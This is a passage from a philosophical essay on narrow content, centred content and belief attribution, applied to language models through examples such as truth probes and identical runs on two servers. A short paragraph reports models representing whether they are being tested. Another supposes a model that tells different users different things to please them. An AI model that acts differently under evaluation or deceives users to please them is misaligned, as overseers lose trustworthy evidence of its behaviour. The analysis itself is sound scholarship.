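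The objection is weaker against context functions for networks, because we defined $f_s$ without assuming that $s$ has any sentence-like structure. But $s$ is the model's whole internal state, which also carries information about the liquid's level and temperature, so we haven't yet isolated a belief about what the liquid is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the difficulty to weighing "that thing over there" without knowing whether the phrase refers to the dog, the dog's leg or the cat beside it. Researchers have sometimes isolated part of a network's state, as Nanda and colleagues did with the direction for "mine" in Othello. If no part of a state can change without affecting the rest, there may be no separate belief for a context function to describe.

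### Ideal environments

Daniel Dennett proposed a way to find narrow contents without assuming inner sentences. We imagine the environments to which an organism, as it is built, would be best suited. He called these its *notional worlds*, and its narrow contents are the propositions true in all of them. The advantages over Fodor's proposal are that we don't need to know any wide contents first and that the method works for animals that can't answer questions.

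Stalnaker objects that being suited to an environment isn't the same as believing that one is in it. A porcupine's quills suit it to a world with predators, even if the porcupine is oblivious to them. Conversely, a man who believes that a homicidal maniac is after him would do best in a world without the maniac, so his notional worlds would leave out the maniac he believes in. Stalnaker suggests that Dennett must mean the worlds a creature is best prepared to *cope* with. This helps with the maniac, but someone trained in martial arts may be well prepared for attackers she doesn't believe exist.

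A language model can be like the porcupine. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with making weapons. The model is then well suited to a world full of users who make such requests, but this isn't evidence that any of its states represents them. Dennett's method also describes the suitability of the model as a whole, so it gives no way to find the content of $s$ in particular, which is a serious defect if the aim is to produce a thought log.

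Stalnaker doubts that psychology needs descriptions of mental states that leave out the person's environment. A full explanation of his movements around Boston, for example, will presumably mention Boston. He accepts that a belief about the water in his taps is in his head, but only in the way that a scorpion bite is on his leg. It wouldn't be a scorpion bite if a scorpion hadn't caused it.

### What to hold constant

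Every row of the table for $s$ assumes that the network in another environment is in the *same* state. In a 1999 paper, Block and Stalnaker argued that the likely standards for sameness all give the wrong results. The encyclopedia presents their argument as a choice between three standards.

The first option is to hold only the vehicle constant. The mental sentence that Oscar uses to think that water is wet could, in some possible mental language, mean that dogs have fur. If we include environments where it means this, the diagonal proposition is true in a world that has furry dogs but nothing like water, so it can't be the narrow content of Oscar's belief.

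Activation vectors have no more meaning in isolation than such a sentence. Suppose that in one layer of a network, text about cats produces the activations (1, 0) and text about dentists produces (0, 1). Now exchange the two units, along with every connection into and out of them. If $h$ is the original list of activations, $W$ the weights through which the next layer reads it, and $P$ the matrix that exchanges the units, then

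$$W h = (W P^{-1})(P h)$$

so the new network computes exactly what the old one did. But in the new network, (1, 0) goes with dentists. Training could have produced either network, depending on the random starting weights. A diagonal that keeps only the vector fixed would therefore run together environments in which it concerns cats and environments in which it concerns dentists.

The second standard is to hold the wide content constant. In the tank example, $s$ would then have to mean that the tank holds H₂O, so $s$ would not be true in $c_1$, where the tank and the writers' lakes contain XYZ. But the model in $c_1$ is an exact duplicate that is right about its tank, and narrow content was supposed to capture what the duplicates share.

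The third is to hold the narrow content constant. This would select the right environments, but we would already have to know the narrow content to use it.

The tank example used a further standard, holding the whole computation constant. The weights, the way the model computes with them, and the text were the same in all four environments. This standard doesn't depend on contents, so it isn't circular. Engineers can also state it exactly for a network, which nobody can do for Oscar's brain. It also handles the exchanged units, because the exchange changes the weights.

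It still allows some strange environments. A network trained on Othello and its twin trained on council meetings carry out the same computation, so the diagonal for a "mine" state is true in a world with no board games, as long as the right councillor belongs to the right faction. Council factions are nearly as different from Othello as furry dogs are from water. A defender of narrow content might accept the result, because nothing inside the network ties its states to discs rather than councillors. But the remaining condition is extremely abstract, amounting to the claim that *whatever the tokens stand for* is arranged in a certain way. Oscar has seen and drunk the liquid he thinks about, so it is harder to imagine a duplicate of him in a world without anything similar.

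### Syntax or holism

Another problem with holding the whole computation constant is that this standard, though exact, is an extreme form of holism. If $s$ can occur only in a network with exactly these weights, then a single update to the weights makes $s$ impossible.

In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Block contrasts holism with two other views of how a content depends on a person's other beliefs. *Atomists* think it doesn't depend on them at all. *Molecularists* think it depends on a small part of them, which people with different theories can share, as when "chase" means "try to catch".

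These distinctions produce a dilemma for Fodor's proposal, which Block named the "mapping theory" in "What Narrow Content Is Not" (1991). If we hold only the vehicle constant, as an atomist would, narrow content is just syntax, the form that a state has apart from any meaning. If we also hold constant everything that gives the vehicle its place in the system, we have brought back holistic conceptual role. A molecularist can try to hold constant only the important connections, but must then specify which ones those are. Aydede (1993), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, argues similarly that theories that base narrow content on functional role either are destructively holistic or cannot specify when two people share a content. He adds that Stich's syntactic theory of mind has the same structure and therefore the same problem.

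Fodor had a possible answer to the holistic half of the dilemma. In 1987 he wrote that narrow content doesn't require a functional-role theory of meaning, because only wide contents have conditions of satisfaction. A state's role doesn't have to supply its truth conditions, because the environment does. The context function could then stay the same while the role changed, as seemed to happen when the dairy fine-tuned its model on reports about leaks.

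That example relied on a loose standard for sameness of state. On the strict standard, a context function takes only environments that contain a network with the right weights and text. Let $E_1$ be the environments for the original model's state and $E_2$ those for the fine-tuned model's. Each environment has one instance of a model marked at its centre, and no instance has both sets of weights, so

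$$E_1 \cap E_2 = \varnothing$$

and the two functions have no arguments in common. They can't be the same function, and there isn't even an environment in which to compare them. To say that the function survived fine-tuning, we have to match a state of the old model with a state of the new one, and the obvious way to do that is by their similar roles.

Suppose we do find a match. The function is then stable because it doesn't depend on what fine-tuning changed. If the new model advises the dairy to check its pipes and the old one didn't, a function that both models share can't explain the difference. Yet Fodor introduced narrow content to explain behaviour. Block avoided this problem in 1986 by treating narrow meaning as something that *determines* a function from contexts to referents and truth values without being identical to it. In his theory, the aspect of meaning that determines the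 function is only part of the aspect that explains behaviour. This seems right for the two models, but then the function can't explain much of the behaviour that narrow content was introduced to explain.

### Restricting the functions

Many functions from environments to contents couldn't be the content of anything. One of them assigns $s$ the content that it is raining in Paris if the number of fish in the sea is even, and the content that Gödel was a logician if the number is odd. The encyclopedia raises the possibility of counting only "computable" functions (those that a mind could somehow implement) as contents. It adds that the algorithm would then be of more interest than the function.

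This restriction fits the tank example poorly. A phone can compute the local time because it receives its location as an input. The dairy's model receives nothing that distinguishes a world of H₂O from a world of XYZ, so no algorithm inside it can return different contents for the two. The function $f_s$ describes how the model relates to its surroundings, but the model doesn't compute it.

An engineer could tell the model where the writers of its training text lived and ask what their word "water" referred to. A capable model would probably answer correctly. But the new text would put the model in a different state from $s$, and it would be reasoning about a *description* of an environment. This procedure departs from Fodor's proposal and is much closer to Chalmers's method, in which a thinker considers a scenario as actual and works out what to conclude.

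### Diagonals in conversation

The diagonal proposition answers Fodor's second concession, because it is true or false at each environment. But we still have to know which environments contain the state, which again raises the problem of what to hold constant. Chalmers objects that the thought that someone is thinking should be false in a world where nobody thinks, but the diagonal proposition is undefined there. He also objects to deriving narrow contents from wide ones, because he considers narrow content at least as fundamental.

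Stalnaker is willing to derive diagonals from ordinary contents because he isn't offering a theory of what is in the head. Suppose Daniels says "Empedocles leaped", and O'Leary takes him to be speaking German and to have said "Empedocles liebt" ("Empedocles loves"). Stalnaker thinks we needn't decide whether the German utterance in the world as O'Leary takes it to be is the same utterance as the English one in the actual world. Both men believe that a particular utterance took place, and this is enough to match the German utterance with the English one. His diagonals are defined only for a limited range of worlds, which the conversation supplies.

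They also differ from anything a thinker could know *a priori*. Suppose someone is unsure whether "7 + 5 = 12" is written in ordinary notation or in base 8, where "12" stands for ten. The diagonal is then true in some possible worlds and false in others, even though the sentence, in its ordinary meaning, is a necessary truth.

An engineer at the dairy could use a diagonal in Stalnaker's way. If she doesn't know where the training text came from or what is in the tank, she can list the four environments $c_1$ to $c_4$. She is asking about the state of the machine in front of her, so she doesn't need a general theory of when two networks are in the same state. If she then learns that the model is right about the tank, she can rule out $c_3$ and $c_4$. The trilemma doesn't undermine this use of diagonals. But the list depends on what she doesn't know, so an engineer who knew more would have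 a different list, even if the model were exactly the same.

### Stalnaker against the epistemic method

Chalmers's method avoids the trilemma in its original form because it doesn't require a scenario to contain the state and doesn't start from wide contents. We would still need to know which actual state we were asking about. Stalnaker replies that the method takes *a priori* knowledge for granted and doesn't explain which facts give a state its content. If the contents are narrow, those facts must be internal, and he doubts that internal facts can give a state its content.

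The clearest internalist account he knows is what David Lewis called *global descriptivism*. It interprets all the non-logical words of a person's theory at once, so the theory claims only that some properties and relations fit together in the way its sentences describe. A theory consisting of "All swans are black" would mean that there are two properties such that everything with the first has the second, which isn't specifically about swans. A richer theory does better, but it still faces the same permutation problem as structural correspondence. Lewis hoped to solve this by requiring the properties to be fairly natural.

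Stalnaker has two objections to any account of this kind. One is that its contents are holistic, and so as unstable as conceptual roles. The astronomer Le Verrier might use "Neptune" for whatever planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus, while his wife uses it for whatever her husband is looking for. Chalmers and Jackson accept this. In their framework, husband and wife still share wide contents, because both use the name for the same planet. Stalnaker finds it peculiar, though, that the contents people have access to are not the ones they need to share to communicate.

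Stalnaker's other objection is that global descriptivism would make our thoughts too indirect. Gareth Evans introduced "Julius" as a name for whoever invented the zip, and people can use the name competently without knowing who Julius is. Stalnaker argues that if global descriptivism is true, we are in this position with every person, substance and property, so "we never know what we are talking about".

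That is a strange conclusion about Oscar, who has been swimming in water all his life. It is much less strange for a model trained only on text, which might well be related to water as we are to Julius. An externalist can still reply that the model's words refer to water through the people who wrote its training text. But the indirectness of narrow contents isn't a good reason to deny that a text-only model has them.

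The instability is more serious for a company that fine-tunes its model every few weeks. Each round changes the narrow contents along with the rest of the model's theory, so a company that follows Chalmers and Jackson will have to compare wide contents to check whether an old mistake is gone.

### After narrow content

Fodor gave up on narrow content in the 1990s. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, say that he later treated content as information, which consists in a relation between brain and world. They think his central problem is whether computation can still "track" such content. A computer responds to the form of its internal states, so in principle the wide contents of those states could vary while the computation stayed the same.

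A network's "water" states and their wide contents could fail to correspond in this way if half of its training text came from Twin Earth, but no one has to deal with such a network. As long as the writers and users are talking about the same liquid that is in the tanks, the states and their wide contents will normally correspond. A company checking its model can therefore usually ignore Twin Earth, although a general theory of content has to cover it.

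This makes it more attractive to treat narrowness as a matter of degree. The encyclopedia suggests that a content is narrower the further we have to go from the actual world to find a duplicate without it. Perfect narrowness might then be an ideal that no content reaches, just as no real surface is perfectly flat. Alternatively, we can measure narrowness against a chosen set of environments $R$. A content $p$ of the state $s$ is narrow relative to $R$ if and only if

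$$f_s(e) = p \text{ for every } e \text{ in } R$$

In the tank example, the content *the tank holds H₂O* is narrow relative to $c_2$, $c_3$ and $c_4$, but not once we add $c_1$, where the writers lived among XYZ.

This definition compares only duplicates, so engineers can hold the whole computation constant without considering what happens after an update. It also doesn't need a language that is neutral between all possible environments. Stalnaker could accept it, because it introduces no second kind of content and only measures how much a wide content depends on the surroundings.

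The choice of $R$ depends on what the interpreter wants to know. If a company's models all learned from text written on Earth, the contents of their "water" states are narrow enough for the company to record in a thought log without further research. But when the phone company's first agent judges that *the caller has cancelled her contract*, the content of its judgment isn't narrow even relative to a single afternoon's calls, because another customer could have called and said exactly the same words.

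## Identical copies and beliefs about one's own situation

Some beliefs are about who, where or when one is, and such a belief can be true for one duplicate and false for another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Varnsen and his exact duplicate sit in identical offices, each thinking "I am in room 250". Varnsen is right, but his twin is in room 251. If their thoughts had the same content, and that content were a set of possible worlds, they would both be right or both be wrong, because the set either includes the world they both live in or doesn't.

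An externalist can deny that Varnsen and his twin share a content, because Varnsen thinks that Varnsen is in room 250 and his twin thinks that Twin Varnsen is. But these propositions leave out the thought "I am in room 250". If Varnsen had lost his memory, he could read in the building's directory that Varnsen was in room 250 without realising that he was in that room. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One throws manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. They live in the same world, so what they don't know can't be a set of possible worlds.

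Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Holton (2005) points out that this combines two ideas: the basic attitude is self-ascription, and its contents are properties, not propositions. Believing that snow is white becomes a special case, in which one ascribes to oneself the property of living in a world where snow is white. Each property corresponds to a set of centred worlds. For Varnsen's thought, the set is

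$$\{(w,x,t) : x \text{ is in room 250 at time } t \text{ in world } w\}$$

Varnsen and his twin can share this *centred content* because it is true of one of them and false of the other.

### One record on two servers

Suppose a company uses a language model to check prescriptions and runs the same weights on two servers. One server receives hospital records, and the other receives fictional records that a program generates so that engineers can test the model. The records contain no names, and both servers happen to receive the same one at the same moment, for a 61-year-old man with a potassium level of 5.9 and a prescription for ramipril. The system prompts also match, so the hospital run and the test run have the same activations. Each run is in a state $r$, which it would express as "these records describe a real patient".

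1. The two runs are duplicates, so $r$ has the same narrow content in both.
2. Both runs are in the same possible world.
3. If that content is a set of worlds, $r$ is true in both runs or false in both.
4. But $r$ is true in the hospital run and false in the test run.

So the narrow content of $r$ isn't a set of worlds. This argument doesn't depend on Putnam's view of "water" or any other view about natural kinds, but it does depend on the program having made up its record, because a copy of the hospital's record would arguably still describe a real patient.

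Adding an agent to the content solves the problem. Let $h$ be the hospital run, $k$ the test run, and

$$C = \{(w,x,t) : \text{the records } x \text{ is reading at } t \text{ in } w \text{ describe a real patient}\}$$

Then $(w,h,t)$ is in $C$ and $(w,k,t)$ is not, so the runs can share $C$ although only one of them is right. The disadvantage is that sharing a centred content isn't the same as agreeing. Two people who each think "I am the rightful king" have the same centred belief, but they disagree about who is king. Similarly, an engineer who found identical entries in the two servers' logs would not know whether there was a patient to worry about until she knew which server each log came from.

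Some models seem to represent whether they are in a test, which is a practical example of centred content. When Anthropic put the activations of Claude models into words, signs that the model suspected a test were far more common in a coding benchmark than in ordinary conversations. A model can respond differently in a test only if the text contains a clue. When the text is the same, as on the two servers, the best it can do is have the right credence. If records like this one come from the hospital nine times as often as from the test program, both runs should have credence 0.9 that the record describes a real patient, even though one run is in a test.

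### A stricter definition of narrow content

In *Précis of narrow content*, a summary of their 2018 book *Narrow Content*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) argue that adding an agent only postpones the problem. Their argument uses a more exact definition of narrowness, which applies to single thoughts. A *thought* is a particular representational state that occurs in an agent at a time, such as $r$ in the hospital run. A *content* determines whether something is true at each *index*, a list of things that truth depends on. The list always includes a world and may include an agent, a time and more. A *content assignment* gives every possible thought exactly one content.

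Each thought also has a *qualitative agential profile*. This covers what the thought is like in itself and how it relates to everything else inside the agent, throughout the agent's history. It describes all this in general terms, without mentioning particular individuals. "Being square" could be part of a profile, but "being Yasmine's 347th neural firing" could not. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, compares two thoughts with the same profile to bricks in the same position in two duplicate houses. If $Q(\tau)$ is the profile of a thought $\tau$, an assignment $C$ is narrow if and only if

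$$Q(\tau) = Q(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; C(\tau) = C(\tau')$$

for all possible thoughts $\tau$ and $\tau'$.

Narrowness alone is too easy to satisfy, since an assignment that gives every thought the content 2+2=4 is narrow. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne therefore look for narrow assignments that meet further conditions. The main one is that the assignment be *truth-conditional*, meaning that each thought's content is true at the thought's own index exactly when the thought is true. The assignment of 2+2=4 fails this condition because 2+2=4 is true at every index, including those of false thoughts.

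### Mirror Man

To show that a kind of index is inadequate, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne look for two thoughts that have the same profile and index but differ in truth. Varnsen and his twin show that an index needs more than a world. Loop Lady shows that adding an agent isn't enough either. She travels back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth while her inner life repeats itself forever, so she has the same "water" thought on both planets, but it is true on one and false on the other. Her inner life has to repeat because a profile includes the agent's history, and without the repetition she would have more memories the second time she had the thought.

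Adding a time to the indices deals with Loop Lady but not with Mirror Man, whose left and right halves are mirror images, including the halves of his brain. The philosopher Kit Fine stands on his left, and a perfect wax copy of Fine stands on his right. He thinks "Kit is human" with each half of his brain, about the figure on that side. The two thoughts have the same profile, so a narrow assignment must give them the same content. They occur in the same world, in the same agent and at the same time, but only the thought about Fine is true. So no narrow assignment that uses these indices can be truth-conditional.

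One could add a location to the index, but further examples raise problems for that too. This is the *parameter proliferation argument*. In a 2018 review of *Narrow Content*, Chalmers accepts that the argument succeeds against Lewis's centred contents. He had already reached this conclusion from David Austin's case, in which a person sees two red-looking dots in a symmetrical visual field and thinks "That is red" about each, but is right about only one. The example doesn't require the person's whole brain to be symmetrical.

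### Two runs in one batch

Something like Mirror Man may exist on ordinary computers. To save time, software often processes several texts together as a *batch*, keeping the activations for each text in separate rows of a table. The same weights $W$ apply to every row:

$$y_i = x_i W$$

so if rows 1 and 2 start out the same, they stay the same. The software also stops the words of one text from affecting another. Suppose that the prescription company moves everything to one machine, and the hospital's record and the made-up one end up in the same batch. The same weights then produce two identical $r$ states on the same chip at the same moment, one true and one false.

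The symmetry isn't perfect, since the rows occupy different places in memory and rounding may differ slightly. But Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne point out that their argument still works if any asymmetries are irrelevant to psychology. These seem irrelevant, because swapping the rows would change only the order of the answers.

If the whole machine is one agent, this is a real case of Mirror Man. If each run is an agent, it is just like Varnsen's case, and Lewis's centred contents can handle it. Whether beliefs belong to weights, instances or characters, it seems better here to count the runs separately, because neither run can use information from the other and nothing in the machine compares their answers. We would hesitate to call a human being one person if the halves of his brain were this isolated.

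Putting both records into a single text would produce one run with two thoughts. But a language model processes text in order, so its computation for the later record can depend on the earlier one, but not vice versa. The two thoughts would have different profiles, and so could have different narrow contents.

Engineers could build a closer match to Mirror Man. Some networks take in an unordered set of items, let every item affect every other, and have to give identical items identical activations. If two cameras sent such a network identical pictures, one of a person and the other of a waxwork, it would have two identical states, and it could combine them in a single decision about how many people to warn of a fire. It would be hard to claim that this network was two agents.

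### Counting agents and thoughts

Anandi Hattiangadi replies that the halves of Mirror Man's brain are in effect two agents. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, similarly asks what makes him one agent rather than a pair of conjoined twins, and whether his halves are functionally integrated. This reply is good for the batch but not for the network with two cameras.

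Jerzak also considers whether being on the left or the right could be part of a thought's profile. If so, Mirror Man's thoughts have different profiles and the argument fails. If not, an internalist could say that content depends on the profile and one outside fact, such as which way the thumb points on a standard glove in Paris. This would concede much less than making content depend on the chemistry of the local water. But Chalmers notes that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne could use other symmetries, such as a spherical agent's, and the network with two cameras has no left or right in the relevant sense.

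A more far-reaching reply assigns contents to whole agents. Byrne thinks this is the traditional way to state the issue, since believing that snow is white is a condition of a person, not an event inside one. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne object with an example of two duplicate brains, each with one belief in its red half and one in its blue half. In one brain, the red half believes $p$ and the blue half believes $q$. In the other, the reverse is true because a baboon is nearby. The environment clearly affects the content of each thought, but both brains believe $p$ and $q$, so they have the same contents when each is treated as a whole agent.

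Byrne answers that we could remove the blue half of each brain. One agent would presumably be left with only the belief that $p$ and the other with only the belief that $q$, so what the agents believe would then depend on the baboon. Jerzak adds that Stalnaker would reject the example, because he doubts that we can pick out a particular belief in the head without first knowing its content.

Byrne doesn't think that his approach saves internalism from Mirror Man. But the encyclopedia reports that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne later found a way to assign contents to agents on which "Mirror Man would not pose a threat". This could work roughly as follows. Mirror Man as a whole takes there to be a human being on each side of him, which is false, and this single verdict doesn't conflict with any other. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's *Reply to Byrne* still argues that assigning contents to thoughts suits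 the usual aims of internalists better. Assigning contents to thoughts also suits a thought log better, because if the network with two cameras counts two people, an engineer needs to know which of its judgments was wrong.

### Particular thoughts as part of the content

Two other replies hold that there are separate thoughts and use the thoughts themselves to tell them apart. *Thought relativism* adds the thought to the index, so two thoughts can have the same content but differ in truth. Chalmers's weaker internalism allows a thought's content to depend on particular things inside the thinker. The table compares these views with Lewis's and with externalism. In it, $r_h$ and $r_k$ are the particular $r$ states in the hospital run and the test run.

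| View | What has to describe a real patient, in the hospital run | What has to describe a real patient, in the test run | Same content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | the records I am reading | the records I am reading | Yes |
| Thought relativism | the records that caused this thought | the records that caused this thought | Yes |
| Weaker internalism | the records that caused $r_h$ | the records that caused $r_k$ | No |
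| Externalism | the hospital's record | the made-up record | No |

On the weaker internalism, duplicates can have different contents, so these contents aren't narrow by the usual test. But they don't depend on the environment either. If the engineers had swapped the cables beforehand, $r_k$ would still have been about whatever records caused it, and it would have been true, but the content that externalists assign to $r_k$ would have changed.

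Chalmers supports his view with a larger version of Mirror Man. A symmetrical thinker lives in a symmetrical galaxy with two people who look alike, and thinks that each of them is being observed. Someone outside the galaxy is watching only one of them. By the reasoning in the original case, the contents of these thoughts can't depend only on the general features of the galaxy. They also depend on which particular person each thought is about, but since both people are inside the galaxy, this doesn't show that the contents depend on anything outside it. Chalmers concludes that Mirror Man refutes the claim that content depends only on general features, but not the weaker claim that it depends only on what is inside the thinker. He thinks this weaker view is still "internalist enough to be interesting". In *Reflections on Mirror Man*, Frank Jackson and Daniel Stoljar distinguish five ways of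 interpreting the case and argue that internalism survives all of them.

The book's chapter on this weaker view, *Quasi-internalism* (2018), calls it "rather unpromising". One problem concerns repeated names. "Derek Parfit is popular if and only if Derek Parfit is popular" seems knowable without evidence. But if each occurrence of the name in someone's thinking refers to whatever caused that occurrence, the two occurrences might refer to different people. Chalmers suggests that the content should involve the type of mental word, which both occurrences share, and that Mirror Man's two names belong to different types. This seems workable but requires an account of what makes two identical names belong to different types.

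Thought relativism avoids every counterexample of this kind, but too easily, because we could give every thought the same content, a function that returns "true" for a thought at a world exactly when the thought is true there. This assignment is narrow and truth-conditional, but we learn nothing from it about what anyone thinks. Jeff Speaks explores other versions of the view in *Galacticism, thought-relativism, quasi-internalism* (2020). According to the encyclopedia, he argues that a version that gives the right results about *a priori* knowledge collapses into the weaker internalism.

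### What a thought actually represents

Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, argue that the definitions in *Narrow Content* leave out the most important requirement. A content assignment can pair thoughts with any contents at all, but internalists are interested only in contents that the thoughts actually represent. If we add this requirement, assignments that give every thought the same content, such as that 2+2=4, no longer make internalism trivial, because someone who thinks that the liquid in a lake is water isn't thinking that 2+2=4.

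Bourget and Mendelovici prefer a view like Chalmers's, on which content depends on particular things inside the thinker. Mirror Man has two experiences, one for each figure, and might think of each figure as the person who caused *this* experience. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne object that a particular event, such as a neural firing, may exist in only one possible world. If so, no two possible thoughts would have the same internal particulars, and every content would trivially depend on them. Bourget and Mendelovici reply that if a thing could exist only in the actual world, its relations to every galaxy would be essential to it, so having it as a part would not be an internal property.

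Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's *Reply to Bourget and Mendelovici* (2022) raises the worry that even an ordinary person's existence may depend on the environment. If a man called Juhani couldn't have existed unless something like a human egg had been fertilised earlier, then the fact that a thought is Juhani's already depends on something outside him. It is less plausible that the hospital run couldn't have existed without a request from the hospital, because the engineers could have sent the same text to the same server themselves.

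Bourget and Mendelovici are right that a content assignment can satisfy the formal conditions without giving what anyone thinks. But their requirement doesn't help an interpreter find the content of $r$, because she is still trying to find out what the state represents. Their use of experiences also works only for a system that has experiences. A particular activation could take the place of an experience, so that $r_h$ would be about the records that caused $r_h$. But the activations depend on the records in the same way whether or not the model represents this dependence. An interpreter would need some evidence that the model represents it before writing "the records that caused this state" in the log instead of "the records I am reading".

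## When an internal state is a belief, and whose belief it is

An interpreter who had settled that state $r$ represents "the records I am reading describe a real patient" still wouldn't know whether the model believed it. The model might be supposing it for an exercise, or working out what a doctor would write next. Philosophers give two main kinds of answer to the question of what it takes to believe something. *Representationalists* hold that a system believes that Paris is in France if one of its internal states represents this and plays the role of a belief in producing its behaviour. *Interpretationists*, also called interpretivists, hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein note that this second view is closely related to *dispositionalism*, on which someone believes that Paris is in France if they are disposed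 to act as if it is.

### Four conditions on a truth probe

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who showed that early truth probes failed on negated sentences, recommend looking for beliefs inside the model. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they explain why the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs don't suit a language model. An experimenter can offer someone a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and see which she picks. He can also ask for her credence $x$ in P and pay her $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if P is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false, so that she maximizes her expected earnings by reporting her real credence. A model can't collect the money and may not want it. But researchers can read and change all its activations, so they can look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

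Suppose a probe has found a direction $w$ along which the activations for "The city of Paris is in France" have high values and those for false statements have low values. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for treating $w$ as a representation of what the model believes, and $w$ can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is *accuracy*. On subjects where the model ought to know the answers, most of the statements that $w$ marks as true should be true, because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does so well. Donald Davidson thought that anyone interpreting an unknown language has to start similarly, by assuming that its speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. One could instead require only that the beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on carefully chosen lies could be reasonable and wrong. Herrmann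 and Levinstein reject this as impractical, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading much of the internet. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, so they have to leave "humans have free will" out of the test set, even though we might want to know a model's opinion on questions like that.

*Coherence* requires that $w$ classify "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, and that it also work for compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but coherent credences in "even" and "odd" add up to 1. Coherence alone is too weak a condition, because properties such as being widely believed can pass many of the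 same checks.

*Uniformity* requires a single method of decoding for every subject. If $w_A$ is the direction that best separates truths from falsehoods about cities, and $w_B$ does the same for plants, we can compare them by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that a probe trained on cities should also work for plants. A value near 0 means that the two directions are almost unrelated. A value of −1 means that the network uses the same line for both subjects but reverses it, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as two methods of decoding and therefore as a failure of uniformity. Uniformity would let researchers use $w$ on subjects where they don't know what the model thinks. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against uniformity, since Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions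 even for statements about cities and the negations of those statements.

Uniformity is probably not a condition on *belief*. Someone whose brain stored geography in one format and botany in another would still have beliefs about both. Herrmann and Levinstein more or less accept this. They say that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them, and they call the requirement pragmatic. The requirement also depends on the available techniques. Probes for complicated sentences tend to work better at later layers, so a method that chose the right layer for each sentence might be uniform even though no fixed direction was.

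The last condition is *use*. Suppose a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" backwards along $w$, and it recommends the newspaper. This would be better evidence of belief than a change in its answer to a true-or-false question, because a state that affected only such answers would do very little of what beliefs do. The test is harder to run for belief than for a grammatical property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, because researchers can't predict the effect of a changed belief without some idea of what the model is trying to do. An honest adviser and a liar, for example, both do better with true beliefs but use them differently.

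### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

An interpretationist doesn't need to find $w$, since a system may have beliefs without an internal state corresponding to each one. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this view to explain how a model could refer to something with a name it has just made up. Suppose the dairy's model infers from its sensor log that a pipe must have cracked, and calls the crack "Delta" in its report. Nobody has used the name for that crack before, so the model can't have inherited its reference from earlier speakers. If the model intended to name the crack, that explains how the name refers to it. According to interpretationism, the model had this intention if the hypothesis that it did explains its behaviour well, and Lederman and Mahowald stress that this doesn't require consciousness or even much intelligence.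 Lederman has also worked with Simon Goldstein on what interpretationism implies about ChatGPT.

Critics of interpretationism think it makes belief too easy to have. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply as it goes. The machine would behave like a thoughtful person, so an interpretationist who considers only behaviour has to credit it with beliefs. A representationalist can point out that nothing in it does any thinking. No real network is like this, because there are far too many conversations to store.

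Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models behave in a way that beliefs and desires would explain. One worry is that a model can only produce text. They reply that some models control robots, and that a human who could act only by writing would still have beliefs. They also cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An older version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously been the player who accepts or refuses. This looks a little like learning to take the other player's perspective, but the earlier game was still in the text the model was given, and might have raised the offer without any such learning.

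Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They divide a task into parts, write and test the code, and change their plans when a test fails. "It thinks the fault is in the login file" is a natural explanation of why an agent opened that file. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: users choose the agents' goals, each session starts without memory of the last, and training produces tendencies that depend on the wording of the prompt. The first doesn't seem serious, since employees also get goals from other people. An agent that keeps notes between sessions largely avoids the second.

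The third is part of the wider problem that small changes to a prompt can produce very different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. Alternatively, one model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without believing all of them. The second reply is risky because we could use it to explain away any inconsistency as a lie. To test it, researchers would need evidence of the model's beliefs other than what it says, so they would still have to examine its internal states.

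Eric Schwitzgebel's view is less all-or-nothing. He is a dispositionalist who thinks that a belief involves many dispositions, including what one would say, do, infer and feel. In one of his examples, Ben learns that the bridge on his way to work is closed, but keeps absent-mindedly driving towards it. Ben has some of the dispositions of someone who believes that the bridge is closed and lacks others. Schwitzgebel calls this *in-between* belief, and thinks that once we have described Ben's dispositions there may be no further fact about whether he really believes it. The edited model that sends tourists to Rome for the Eiffel Tower but can't complete "Rome has a tower called" also has only some of the relevant dispositions. In-between belief is different from indeterminacy of content, because it may be perfectly clear what Ben half believes.

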